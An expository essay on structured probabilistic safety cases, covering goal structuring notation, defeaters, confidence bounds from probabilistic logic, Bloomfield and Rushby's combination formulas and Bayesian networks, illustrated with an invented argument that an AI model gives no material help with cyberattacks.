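# Structured probabilistic safety cases and whether outsiders can audit them

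## Safety cases, their diagrams and their probabilities

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore platforms, and in recent years AI developers and governments have considered them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most safety cases consist of prose and diagrams. In a structured probabilistic safety case, the author also writes the claims as a formal model, in which logical rules link the claims and each claim has a probability. A reader can then calculate how much confidence in the conclusion is justified by the rest of the argument.

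*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means here), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. The conclusion, or top-level claim, has to concern an outcome, so a record that the developer ran the recommended tests is not a safety case without an argument that passing those tests makes the system safe enough. The developer has the burden of proof, and readers are to treat the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

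The developer usually writes the case before a large decision, such as whether to release an AI model or license a reactor. A reviewer then examines the case, and it goes to whoever decides, often a board of directors or a regulator. The reviewer can be a person or an organization, either part of the developer or outside it. Sometimes the regulator both reviews and decides. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), reviewers check that the developer has built a good argument rather than rebuilding it themselves, though they may commission their own analyses that add new evidence.

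### From narrative to diagram

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for plant designs in the 1950s, after the 1957 accident at Windscale, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the wider practice to the Robens Report of 1972, which argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. Support for safety cases grew after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and another on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988. The Piper Alpha inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade of their adoption, though this before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the safety cases. Buhl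 and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

Early safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, engineers preparing a British case for an American reactor design found no good way to include its computerised shutdown system in such a narrative, and they began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. These arguments were still written as long passages of prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who studied industrial safety cases in the 1990s, had to annotate and cross-reference each one to work out its structure. The cases often contained a convincing argument, but, in words that Rushby quotes, "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader."

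This dissatisfaction led to two notations. Researchers at the University of York devised goal structuring notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to draw a safety argument as linked goals, strategies, evidence and context. Adelard, a London consultancy, developed claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), which Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of the research institute SRI now use in their Assurance 2.0 method. An author who follows Assurance 2.0 first checks the argument's logic, then looks for objections, and only after that assigns numbers.

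### One argument in three forms

The following example is invented, and much simpler than any real case. A developer wants to release an AI model and writes:

> The model gives no material help with serious cyberattacks. Our security staff assembled test tasks covering the relevant skills, and the model failed them even when experienced engineers wrote the prompts and supplied suitable tools. We expect these results to hold in deployment.

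This is an inability argument, which claims that the system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. A control argument would grant that the system has the ability and point to safeguards. The paragraph is easy to read, but readers have to work out for themselves that the conclusion depends on every one of several separate claims, and that "we expect" could mean near certainty or a hunch. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates the danger of such wording with the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which different officials took the phrase "fair chance" to mean different things.

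In GSN, the same argument is a diagram made from six kinds of element. The reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. The table lists GSN's elements beside their nearest CAE equivalents.

| GSN element | Content | CAE counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim, written as a full sentence | Claim |
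| Strategy (parallelogram) | How the lower goals support the one above | Argument |
| Solution (circle) | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
| Context | Scope, definitions or background documents | No settled counterpart |
| Assumption (oval marked A) | A statement the author leaves without support | A sideclaim left unsupported |
| Justification (oval marked J) | Why the author thinks a goal or strategy acceptable | The justification written into an argument step |

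At the top of the example's diagram sits a rectangle with the top-level claim, T: "the model gives no material help with serious cyberattacks". A line runs down from it to a parallelogram, "argue from failure on relevant tests", and from there three more lines run to three rectangles:

- A: "the test tasks cover the skills that matter"
- B: "the model fails them when properly prompted"
- C: "the results carry over to deployment"

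These are subclaims, claims offered in support of the claim above them. Under each is a circle that points to evidence: a specialist's review of the task list for A, the test logs for B, and a comparison of the test set-up with the planned product for C. All these lines have solid arrowheads, which mark support. Lines with hollow arrowheads attach a context element beside T, which defines "material" and "serious", and an oval beside the strategy, which states the assumption that a model unable to complete such tasks itself also gives no material help to a person attempting them.

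That assumption is easy to overlook in the prose version because it isn't written down. A model might fail to complete any task from start to finish and still save a competent attacker weeks of work, in which case A, B and C could all be true while T was false. Users of Assurance 2.0 record such a condition as a sideclaim, which states when the step from the subclaims to the claim above them is sound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives another example in a hypothetical case. Three subclaims are meant to show that a developer would detect a new type of AI-assisted attack and take the system offline within seven days. The conclusion follows only with a sideclaim that the three activities run one after another without delay. A reviewer who sees that sideclaim written out can ask whether the handovers between activities would cause delays.

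Bloomfield and Rushby require the subclaims and the sideclaim together to entail the claim above. They argue that if the lower claims merely "strongly suggest" the upper one, either the reasoning is fallacious or the author has left out a subclaim. GSN is less strict and lets an author connect goals directly to lower goals with no strategy or justification. Rushby thinks this is dangerous because each reader may silently supply a different one. He also reports a dispute over what a context element means. Some read it as a further claim about the system, some as additional information and some as a bare definition, so two people can approve the same diagram while disagreeing about what it commits the developer to. The SCSC standard states that using GSN does not establish the truth of the argument.

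The third form is the one that a reader can calculate with. It consists of a rule and some numbers:

- A and B and C imply T
- confidence in A: 0.9
- confidence in B: 0.85
- confidence in C: 0.8

The rule is a logical constraint that limits which claims can be true together. It excludes only the case where A, B and C are all true and T is false. It depends on the assumption about partial help, so anyone who rejects that assumption should reject the rule. T may still be true if A, B or C is false. For example, if the tests were poor, A is false, but the model may be harmless for reasons the tests didn't examine. Together, the three numbers and the rule put a computable limit on how confident anyone can consistently be in T.

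### Reasons to doubt the argument

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument. Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence that a claim is false. In the example, an outside tester getting the model to complete one of the tasks would be a rebutting defeater for B. An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence, for instance by showing that the test software crashed during a third of the runs and the logs counted the crashes as failures. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the inference from it. For example, the logs may be accurate but record only one attempt at each task, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do in a hundred attempts.

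GSN authors can draw a challenge as a dashed line to whatever it attacks, and put a cross over anything it defeats. *Assurance 2.0 (2020)*, the manifesto for the method, says that recording defeaters is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever supports a conclusion one already favours. A developer who has spent a year on a model is likely to have this bias. The method requires the author to answer each defeater or, if its risk is judged acceptable, leave it unresolved as a residual doubt.

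The test logs for B directly establish something like "the model completed none of the tasks in these runs". B goes beyond that, because it concerns what the model does when *properly* prompted. Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to show these as two steps, first to a claim about something measured and then to a claim about something useful. A reviewer would look for the undercutting defeater about repeated attempts in the second step.

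### Two different probabilities

A safety case can contain two kinds of number, which are easily confused. The first is part of a claim. For example, in a sketch of an AI safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least 10⁻⁷ per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. "The risk is below that figure" is a claim about the system and its surroundings, and it is either true or false. The second kind is confidence, a person's probability that a claim is true. Doubt is one minus confidence, so the doubts in A, B and C are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. All the numbers in that example are of this second kind.

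Barrett and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster to explain the difference. She predicts sun all day tomorrow, and if such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, she might add that she is 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes how reliable her forecasting is, so she could also be 95% confident in a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain".

The two can pull against each other. A developer may claim that a system poses no cyber risk whatever, and deserve little confidence, or claim only that the chance of damage above some sum is under some percentage, and deserve more. A high confidence figure therefore means little until one has looked at how much the claim commits the developer to. Bloomfield (2024), in slides for a panel, combines the two quantities in a formula for equipment that must work on demand:

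expected probability of failure = (target × confidence) + (worst case × doubt)

The target is the failure probability the developer claims, and the worst case is an upper bound on the failure probability if that claim is wrong. If, for illustration, the target is 0.001, the confidence is 0.95 and the worst case is 0.1, the expected failure probability is 0.00095 + 0.005, or about 0.006. This is six times the target, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong.

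Engineers' confidence in a system can also support safety claims that testing alone cannot. Catastrophic failures in airliners must be rarer than about one in 10⁹ hours of flight, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take some 115,000 years. With no other information, a system that has run without failure has only about an even chance of doing so for as long again. If engineers are already 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as it already has. Aircraft certification therefore relies heavily on a number for the engineers' confidence, and the value of that number depends on their grounds for it.

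The example's 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 are also judgements, preferably a considered consensus among people who know the subject, not measured frequencies. Bloomfield and Rushby think such numbers can sharpen a decision if used carefully, but they cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as a warning. Its engineers had serious worries about seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated how much was unknown.

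### When claims share a weakness

Three separate confidence figures do not determine whether the claims are independent. Two claims are independent if learning whether one is true would not change a person's confidence in the other. It is doubtful that B and C meet this condition. Suppose the engineers who wrote the prompts had little experience of drawing out a model's abilities. Then B is less likely to be true, because better prompts might have produced successes, and so is C, because some users will write better prompts. Someone who learned that B was false should therefore become less sure of C.

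If we picture a hundred equally likely ways the world might be, B is false in 15 of them and C in 20. The 15 may all lie among the 20, as a single shared weakness would tend to cause, or the two groups may not overlap at all. Both claims hold in 80 worlds in the first case and 65 in the second, though B has a probability of 0.85 and C of 0.8 in each. A model that doesn't state how B and C depend on each other is therefore incomplete.

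Shared weakness has the opposite effect when several pieces of evidence support one claim. A second round of tests with the same tasks and prompts adds little to B, because anyone who had seen the first round could have predicted the results. Tests by a different team with different methods add more, because their results were harder to predict. Logically, every subclaim under a claim must be true, but its effect on the probabilities depends on whether it covers a separate danger or covers the same danger in another way.

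An outside reviewer who receives the example in its third form could have several doubts. The tasks may miss a skill that attackers need, or the rule may not hold for a model that helps without finishing the job. The 0.85 may be too high. B and C may share a weakness that nobody mentioned, and there may be a fourth claim that the developer overlooked. Some of these doubts concern the argument as written, and others concern logs, prompts and staff that the reviewer may never see. Which of these doubts can an outsider test with a written model of the argument?

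## Calculating confidence when the claims obey logical rules

The rule and the three confidence figures in the example imply a lowest and a highest probability for T, the claim that the AI model gives no material help with serious cyberattacks, but not a single value. A reviewer can calculate both limits from the written model alone. The underlying theory, probabilistic logic, goes back to George Boole, who asked in *The Laws of Thought* (1854) when probabilities assigned to logically connected statements could all be right together, and called the requirements "conditions of possible experience". Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, credit the logician Theodore Hailperin with restating Boole's problem as a linear program, a type of calculation explained below. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, developed the same idea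 for expert systems, AI programs whose rules came from human specialists who were often unsure of them.

### The lowest and highest possible confidence

Each of A, B, C and T is either true or false, which gives sixteen combinations. The rule "A and B and C imply T" excludes the one in which A, B and C are true and T is false, leaving fifteen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* defines an argument as valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so a valid argument from A, B and C to T excludes the same combination.

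The calculation gives each of the fifteen combinations an unknown probability. These probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The probabilities of the combinations in which A is true must add up to 0.9, those in which B is true to 0.85, and those in which C is true to 0.8. Confidence in T is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which T is true. The calculation finds the smallest and largest values of this sum that the conditions allow. Because the conditions and the confidence in T are all plain sums, these two problems are linear programs, which standard software can solve.

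With so few claims, one can also find the lowest possible confidence in T by hand. If there are again a hundred equally likely worlds, A is false in 10 of them, B in 15 and C in 20, so at most 45 worlds contain a false subclaim and at least 55 contain none. The rule makes T true in those 55. Nothing requires T to be true in the others, so the lowest possible confidence is 0.55, which the following assignment reaches.

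| A | B | C | T | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | 0.55 |
| false | true | true | false | 0.10 |
| true | false | true | false | 0.15 |
| true | true | false | false | 0.20 |

The rule also never makes T false, so confidence in T can be as high as 1. Without assumptions about how A, B and C depend on each other, confidence in T therefore lies between 0.55 and 1.

The general form of the hand calculation, for n claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, is:

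max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n claims are true) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ)

These are Fréchet bounds, the lowest and highest probabilities that a combination of claims can have when nothing is known about their dependence. For "A and B and C" they are 0.55 and 0.8. The probability is 0.8 if A and B are false only in worlds that are among the 20 where C is false. The probability of T can be higher than 0.8, because T may be true for reasons outside the argument.

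Knowing how the claims depend on each other raises the lower bound on confidence in T. If A, B and C are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612, so confidence in T is at least 0.612. If C is false whenever B is, which a shared weakness in the prompting might cause, and A is independent of both, the lower bound is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Independence is therefore an assumption that someone has to defend, and here it gives a higher figure than the stated numbers alone support.

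Confidence in T has an upper limit only if the author adds a rule about what would make T false. Without one, a developer can claim 0.999 confidence in T without contradiction. Suppose the developer also accepts that an AI model which completes relevant tasks when properly prompted gives material help. In symbols, A and not-B imply not-T. B is false in 15 worlds and A is false in 10, so A is true and B is false in at least 5. T is false in those 5, so confidence in T cannot exceed 0.95.

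Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them while obeying the logical constraints. Under both rules, 0.97 for T is incoherent with the other three figures, and so is 0.5. Anyone holding these figures has to change one of them or give up a rule. Hansen and colleagues describe a second linear program that finds the smallest total change needed to restore coherence. It can penalise changes more heavily for figures people are surer of. If confidence in T is 0.5, for instance, the smallest total change is 0.05.

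The rule itself may be doubtful, perhaps because a reader rejects the assumption about partial help. For an argument with one premise, Nilsson derives limits on the conclusion from the confidence in the premise and in the rule:

rule + premise − 1 ≤ conclusion ≤ rule

If confidence in the original rule is 0.9 instead of 1, and the second rule is left out, the range for T becomes 0.45 to 0.9. The rule counts as true whenever A, B or C is false, so 0.9 confidence in it is different from a 90% chance that T holds if A, B and C all do. That chance is a conditional probability, which needs a different constraint and gives a range of about 0.5 to 0.95.

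Assessors who cannot agree on single figures can enter ranges. If they put A between 0.85 and 0.95, B between 0.8 and 0.9, and C between 0.7 and 0.9, the lower bound on T drops to 0.35. Nilsson also describes ways to choose one number from the resulting interval. One is to take the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds as little information as possible to what the assessors stated. Such a number comes partly from a convention, which a reader would want to know.

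The main practical obstacle is size, because the number of combinations doubles with every added claim and passes a million at twenty claims. Nilsson thought most realistic problems were too large to solve directly. By 1999, Hansen and colleagues had reported exact solutions for problems with several hundred statements. Their method starts with a few combinations and repeatedly searches for another that would improve the answer. For smaller problems, *Probability bounds of logical expressions* documents an R function that takes a list of constraints and returns the lowest and highest possible probability of a chosen statement.

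*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of linear program for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. In one example, an agent uses a tool to remove confidential details from a file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal tool fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.272. With no assumption about dependence, the worst case is 0.3, which occurs if the tool fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not. A monitor that blocks any transfer with a leak probability of 0.3 or more would allow this one if it assumed independence, but block it if it used the worst case.

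The difference can be much larger if the agent runs the same tool twice on the same file. A calculation that assumes independence squares the probability of failure, but a tool that missed a detail the first time will miss it again.

### From the evidence upwards

Bloomfield and Rushby published a new method for Assurance 2.0 in December 2025. The assessor works upwards from the evidence one step at a time, passing a single number from each step to the next, instead of searching through combinations of all the claims in a case.

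At the bottom, the assessor estimates the probability of a useful claim given a measured one. For B, this is the probability that the model fails the tasks when properly prompted, given that it completed none of them in the recorded runs. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the assessor first check whether the evidence discriminates between the claim and its opposite. One measure for this came from the statistician I. J. Good, and the idea dates back to his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing:

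log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

If the test logs would look the same either way, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the logs are worthless as evidence. Suppose instead that a model that can't do the tasks would certainly have produced these logs, and that a capable model would have produced them 25% of the time because the engineers prompted it badly. The ratio is then 4. By Bayes' rule, an assessor with 0.6 confidence in B before the tests should have 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) afterwards, which is about 0.86. The answer depends on the 25%, which an outsider who knows nothing about the engineers' skill can hardly check. *Assurance 2.0* recommended rough grades such as "low" and "high" rather than numbers for most comparisons of this type.

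Above the evidence, every step has the same outer form:

confidence in parent = (combined confidence in subclaims) × (confidence in sideclaim)

The "parent" is the claim that the step supports. "If the sideclaim holds, the subclaims imply the parent" is equivalent to "the sideclaim and the subclaims together imply the parent", so confidence in the parent rests on the probability that the sideclaim and the subclaims are all true. By the chain rule of probability, this equals confidence in the sideclaim multiplied by confidence in the subclaims given the sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby then assume that the truth of the sideclaim does not affect confidence in the subclaims, so the separate confidences in the sideclaim and the subclaims can be multiplied. An assessor who doubts the inference for another reason can multiply by a further factor. In their example, a subclaim at 0.8, a sideclaim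 at 0.9 and an inference factor of 0.95 give a confidence of 0.684 in the parent.

In the cyberattack example, the sideclaim is the assumption about partial help. If confidence in it is 0.9 and the subclaims are independent, the result is 0.612 × 0.9, or about 0.55. The product leaves out cases where the sideclaim is false but T is still true, so in that respect it is conservative.

### Sum of doubts and product

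In their work up to 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby combined subclaims with one of two formulas, whatever the subclaims were about. The more cautious one is the sum of doubts:

doubt in parent ≤ doubt₁ + doubt₂ + … + doubtₙ

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of at least one false premise cannot exceed the sum of the separate doubts. Adams and Levine stated this in 1975 as an elementary theorem about deduction. In the example, the doubts of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 add up to 0.45, so confidence in T is at least 0.55. The linear program gave the same lower bound, because one minus the sum of the doubts is the lower Fréchet bound. This bound requires the argument to be valid, but it holds however the premises depend on each other.

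The other formula, the product, multiplies the confidences and gives 0.612. It follows from the chain rule if the subclaims are independent.

Both results fall as the number of premises grows. Adams and Levine point to the lottery paradox, in which one of a thousand tickets wins. The claim that a given ticket loses has a doubt of only 0.001, but the conclusion that all the tickets lose is certainly false. If a safety case needs fifty claims, each at 0.99, the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0.5 and the product gives about 0.61. Barrett and colleagues note that the two methods give closer results when confidence is high. For three claims at 0.99, both give about 0.97.

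Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use. They found that the calculated confidence in the top-level claim was always very low and hardly depended on the structure of the argument. For example, multiplying 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 gives 0.612 whether all three are combined in one step or two are first combined in an intermediate claim. Extra support for a claim can even reduce the result. Suppose that testing makes an engineer 95% confident in a claim, and that a different analysis alone would have made her 90% confident. Having both should make her more confident, but the product is only 0.855.

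I would not call the low figures errors.

If a conclusion really needs fifty uncertain claims, the argument may support a confidence of no more than 0.5, though the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby keep both formulas as supplements because a sharp drop in confidence can draw attention to a weak subclaim or to a step with very many subclaims. They also accept the product as exactly right for one type of step, in which each subclaim builds on the ones before it.

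### Other ways for subclaims to support a parent

In the new method, Bloomfield and Rushby consider all the scenarios consistent with the background of the case, each with a probability. A concern is a scenario in which the parent claim would be false. A step has several subclaims because each one eliminates some of the concerns, and the assessor estimates how much they eliminate together.

In the diversity case, different methods support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging code that a fault might activate. Testing supports the claim with 0.95 confidence, and static analysis, which examines a program without running it, supports it with 0.90. The two together cover everything that either covers, so one adds the two figures and subtracts the overlap, which would otherwise count twice. If the methods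 are independent, static analysis covers the same share of testing's territory as it does of the whole, and the overlap is 0.95 × 0.90. The result simplifies to the product of doubts:

doubt in parent = doubt₁ × doubt₂ × … × doubtₙ

In this example, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 0.995. The final figure then depends heavily on the sideclaim that the methods are diverse and independent. If confidence in the sideclaim is 0.9, the final figure is just under 0.90, below the 0.95 for testing alone. Independence also matters more when the separate confidences are low. For two subclaims at 0.49, the formula gives 0.74, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.49, if they cover the same concerns, to 0.98, if they cover entirely different ones.

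The product of doubts for A, B and C gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.997. This is wrong for the cyberattack example even if the three doubts are independent. The formula requires each subclaim to be enough to establish the parent by itself, because it leaves the parent in doubt only where every subclaim is false. A good list of test tasks (A) is not enough to show that a model is harmless. If A is true and B is false, the tasks are relevant and the model can complete them, which is a reason to think T is false. A developer who accepted the second rule above, with its ceiling of 0.95, would contradict it by reporting 0.997.

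Multiplying the doubts together is justified only if three separate rules, "A implies T", "B implies T" and "C implies T", replace the rule "A and B and C imply T". With those three rules and no assumption about dependence, the linear program gives a minimum confidence in T of 0.9, the highest of the three confidences. Assuming independence raises that minimum to 0.997.

That 0.9 is also the result in what Bloomfield and Rushby call the containment case, where one subclaim covers every concern that the others cover:

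confidence in parent = max(confidence₁, …, confidenceₙ)

The weaker subclaims then add nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, but they keep the formula as a cautious limit for diversity arguments when nobody can justify assuming independence.

In the partitioned case, the subclaims divide the concerns among them, for instance by hazard or by operating condition. The assessor gives each part a weight for its share of the total concern, with weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

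confidence in parent = weight₁ × confidence₁ + … + weightₙ × confidenceₙ

Each confidence applies only within its own part. For two hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby use three parts, because the hazards may also occur together. They assign 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else, with confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 respectively. The average, weighted by risk, is 0.905. Multiplying this by 0.99, the confidence in the sideclaim that the parts are separate and complete, gives about 0.896.

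This calculation assumes that the actual situation falls into exactly one part, and it gives the probability that the claim about that part is true. The probability that all three claims are true is a different quantity, which cannot exceed 0.80. An assessor has to know which of the two applies to the parent claim, since "the system will be safe in whatever condition it meets" and "the system has no dangerous flaw in any condition" can have different probabilities.

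In the cumulative case, all the subclaims are needed and each builds on the earlier ones, as in Barrett and colleagues' argument about detecting an attack and withdrawing the system within a week. The chain rule then applies directly:

confidence in parent = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

The claims don't need to be independent, because each later probability is conditional on the earlier claims. The assessor has to supply the probabilities in that form. The probability that the system goes offline within a day can differ from the probability that it does so given that someone has detected the attack.

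### One set of figures, seven results

In a table, Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas' results for a step whose three subclaims have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the same figures as in the cyberattack example. The results range from 0.55 to 0.997.

| Formula | Calculation | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | All subclaims needed, any dependence | 0.55 |
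| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | All needed, independent | 0.612 |
| Cumulative chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | All needed, later figures conditional on earlier claims | 0.761 |
| Simple average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | Separate parts of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | Separate parts with stated weights | 0.865 |
| Containment | max(0.9, 0.85, 0.8) | Each sufficient, one covers the rest | 0.9 |
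| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | Each sufficient, doubts independent | 0.997 |

The weighted average here corrects a mistake in the original, which pairs the weight of 0.3 with 0.8 and the weight of 0.2 with 0.85. Those pairings give 0.86, not the printed 0.865.

The inputs change meaning from row to row, so the spread does not measure uncertainty about one argument. Both averages treat the three figures as confidences within separate parts. The chain uses only the 0.9 and replaces 0.85 and 0.8 with conditional figures, 0.89 and 0.95, that a reader cannot derive from them. Containment and the product of doubts use all three original figures, but they apply only when each subclaim is sufficient on its own.

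Only the first three rows fit A, B and C, since T depends on all three claims. An assessor who knows nothing about dependence should report at least 0.55, and one who can defend independence at least 0.612. To justify the chain's 0.761, an assessor would have to explain why confidence in C rises from 0.8 to 0.95 once A and B are true. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several formulas when the dependence is unclear and looking more closely if the choice makes a large difference. For dependencies too complex for a chain, they use Bayesian networks, in which arrows and probability tables specify how each uncertain quantity depends on others.

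### Logic and objections before numbers

None of these formulas can detect a missing premise. If the developer deletes C, the claim that the test results carry over to deployment, the argument becomes worse, but the confidence calculated from the sum of doubts rises from 0.55 to 0.75 and the product rises from 0.612 to 0.765. A developer could therefore get a better number by leaving out a premise, so Bloomfield and Rushby allow a number only after the argument has passed two other examinations.

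In the first examination, which concerns logic, the assessor asks whether each step's subclaims and sideclaim entail the parent claim, and then whether the subclaims and sideclaim have good enough evidence and justifications to be accepted as true. Without C, A and B would not entail T, because a model could fail relevant tests in the laboratory and still help attackers once customers connect it to other tools.

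The second examination deals with defeaters, and its standard is that no credible new information would change the verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the defeaters that remain as residual doubts into three groups by risk. A significant doubt is above the threshold of concern and must be removed or mitigated. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many together may exceed it. For example, a program-analysis tool may leave questions that people must settle by hand, and ten of these might be tolerable but a hundred might not. Other doubts are negligible even in large numbers. When calculating confidence, the assessor may leave out the accepted doubts or give each a probability of doing no harm and carry that probability up through the argument, as with any other claim.

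Many rival methods combine logic, objections and strength in a single calculation, and Bloomfield and Rushby blame this for most of the implausible results that critics have produced from them. In an average, for example, many strong subclaims can hide a very weak one. If the logical examination works, it will already have rejected that subclaim. This defence depends on how strict the examination is, because someone still has to decide whether a claim held with 0.8 confidence, like C, counts as true. The formulas don't determine this.

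After these examinations, the calculation has the smaller role of showing where doubt remains and what it would take to reduce it. By the sum of doubts, halving the doubt in C raises the lower bound for T from 0.55 to 0.65, while halving the doubt in A raises it only to 0.60, so further work on the deployment comparison may be more useful than work on the task list. Such comparisons are most useful where standards require different levels of assurance for different risks, as they do for aircraft software. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) likewise treats confidence as a judgement from positive, negative and residual perspectives that no single measurement can replace. A low or surprising number can also lead the assessor to recheck the logic, for instance when it shows that nobody was very sure of a claim everyone had accepted as true.

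## Bayesian networks and belief functions built from safety arguments

A Bayesian network can represent how the claims in the cyberattack example depend on each other, which the three confidence figures don't show. It is a graph without loops whose nodes are uncertain quantities. An arrow from one node to another means that the value of the first affects the probabilities of the second. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

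The simplest network for the example has arrows from A (the tasks cover the skills that matter), B (the model fails them when properly prompted) and C (the results carry over to deployment) to T (the AI model gives no material help with serious cyberattacks). No arrows lead to A, B or C, so each needs only one probability, here 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 respectively. The table for T has eight rows, one for each true/false combination of A, B and C. The rule "A and B and C imply T" fills only the row in which all three are true, with a probability of 1, and the author has to supply the other seven. With 0 in all seven, confidence in T is 0.612, the product of the three confidences. With 0.5 in each, it is 0.612 + 0.388 × 0.5, or about 0.81. The network's result can therefore depend heavily on guesses about cases in which at least one premise is false.

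A missing arrow is also an assumption, because the network treats A, B and C as independent if no arrows connect them and they have no common cause. To represent the shared weakness in prompting, the author has to add a node W, "the engineers prompted the AI model badly", with arrows to B and C. The invented table below keeps the original confidence in both claims.

| Claim | If W is true (0.2) | If W is false (0.8) | Overall |
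|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The probability that B and C are both true is now 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.72, compared with 0.68 if they were independent. Multiplying by 0.9 for A gives a minimum of about 0.65 for T.

Networks are most useful when new information arrives. Suppose an outside tester gets the AI model to complete one of the tasks, so that B is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of W rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.55 / 0.15, or about 0.73. Bad prompting also makes C less likely, so the probability of C falls from 0.8 to about 0.53. The network without W would leave it at 0.8. If a reviewer instead establishes that the engineers prompted the model well, the probability of B rises to 0.95, that of C to 0.90 and the minimum for T to 0.77. Standard software does these calculations for much larger networks.

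### Translating a GSN diagram

Drawing a network from scratch for every safety case takes judgement, and several researchers have tried to derive one from the case's existing diagram. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) give the most explicit procedure in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*. They first define what it means for a claim to be true, because they think experts may otherwise interpret the same claim differently, so their stated degrees of belief could not be compared.

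The definitions come from model theory, the branch of logic that studies when formal sentences are true. In that field, a "model" is a precise description of one way the world might be, specifying which things exist and what properties and relations they have. These descriptions are called worlds here to avoid confusion with AI models. A claim is a sentence in a formal language, and it is true if the world that matches the actual system satisfies it. The formal language only makes the definitions exact, so nobody has to write the safety case in it.

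A context is an axiom, a sentence that is true in every world under consideration. In one of their examples, a safety case concludes that all identified hazards are sufficiently mitigated, because engineers have eliminated hazard H1 and shown that hazard H2 occurs less than once in a million hours. The conclusion does not follow from these two premises alone, because there could be a third identified hazard. The context "the identified hazards are H1 and H2" excludes every world with a third identified hazard. In the cyberattack example, the context element that defines "material" and "serious" would exclude worlds in which those words mean something else.

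An inference rule is sound if its conclusion is true in every world in which its premises are true. Evidence is a claim known to be true because someone has examined the relevant part of the world, such as "the software passed this test suite". The axioms and the evidence usually leave many possible worlds, some in which the conclusion is true and others in which it is false. Nešić and colleagues define belief in a conclusion accordingly:

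belief in conclusion = P(the world satisfies it, given that the world satisfies the axioms and the evidence)

They then assign each GSN element a logical role and a node.

| GSN element | Logical role | Node in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | True or false, with arrows from its premises, its rule and any definitions |
| Strategy | Inference rule | Sound or unsound, with arrows from its justification |
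| Solution | Evidence | Fixed as true |
| Assumption or justification | Axiom | Fixed as true |
| Context that defines terms | Axiom | Fixed as true |
| Context that refers to another goal | Claim | True or false, with its own support |

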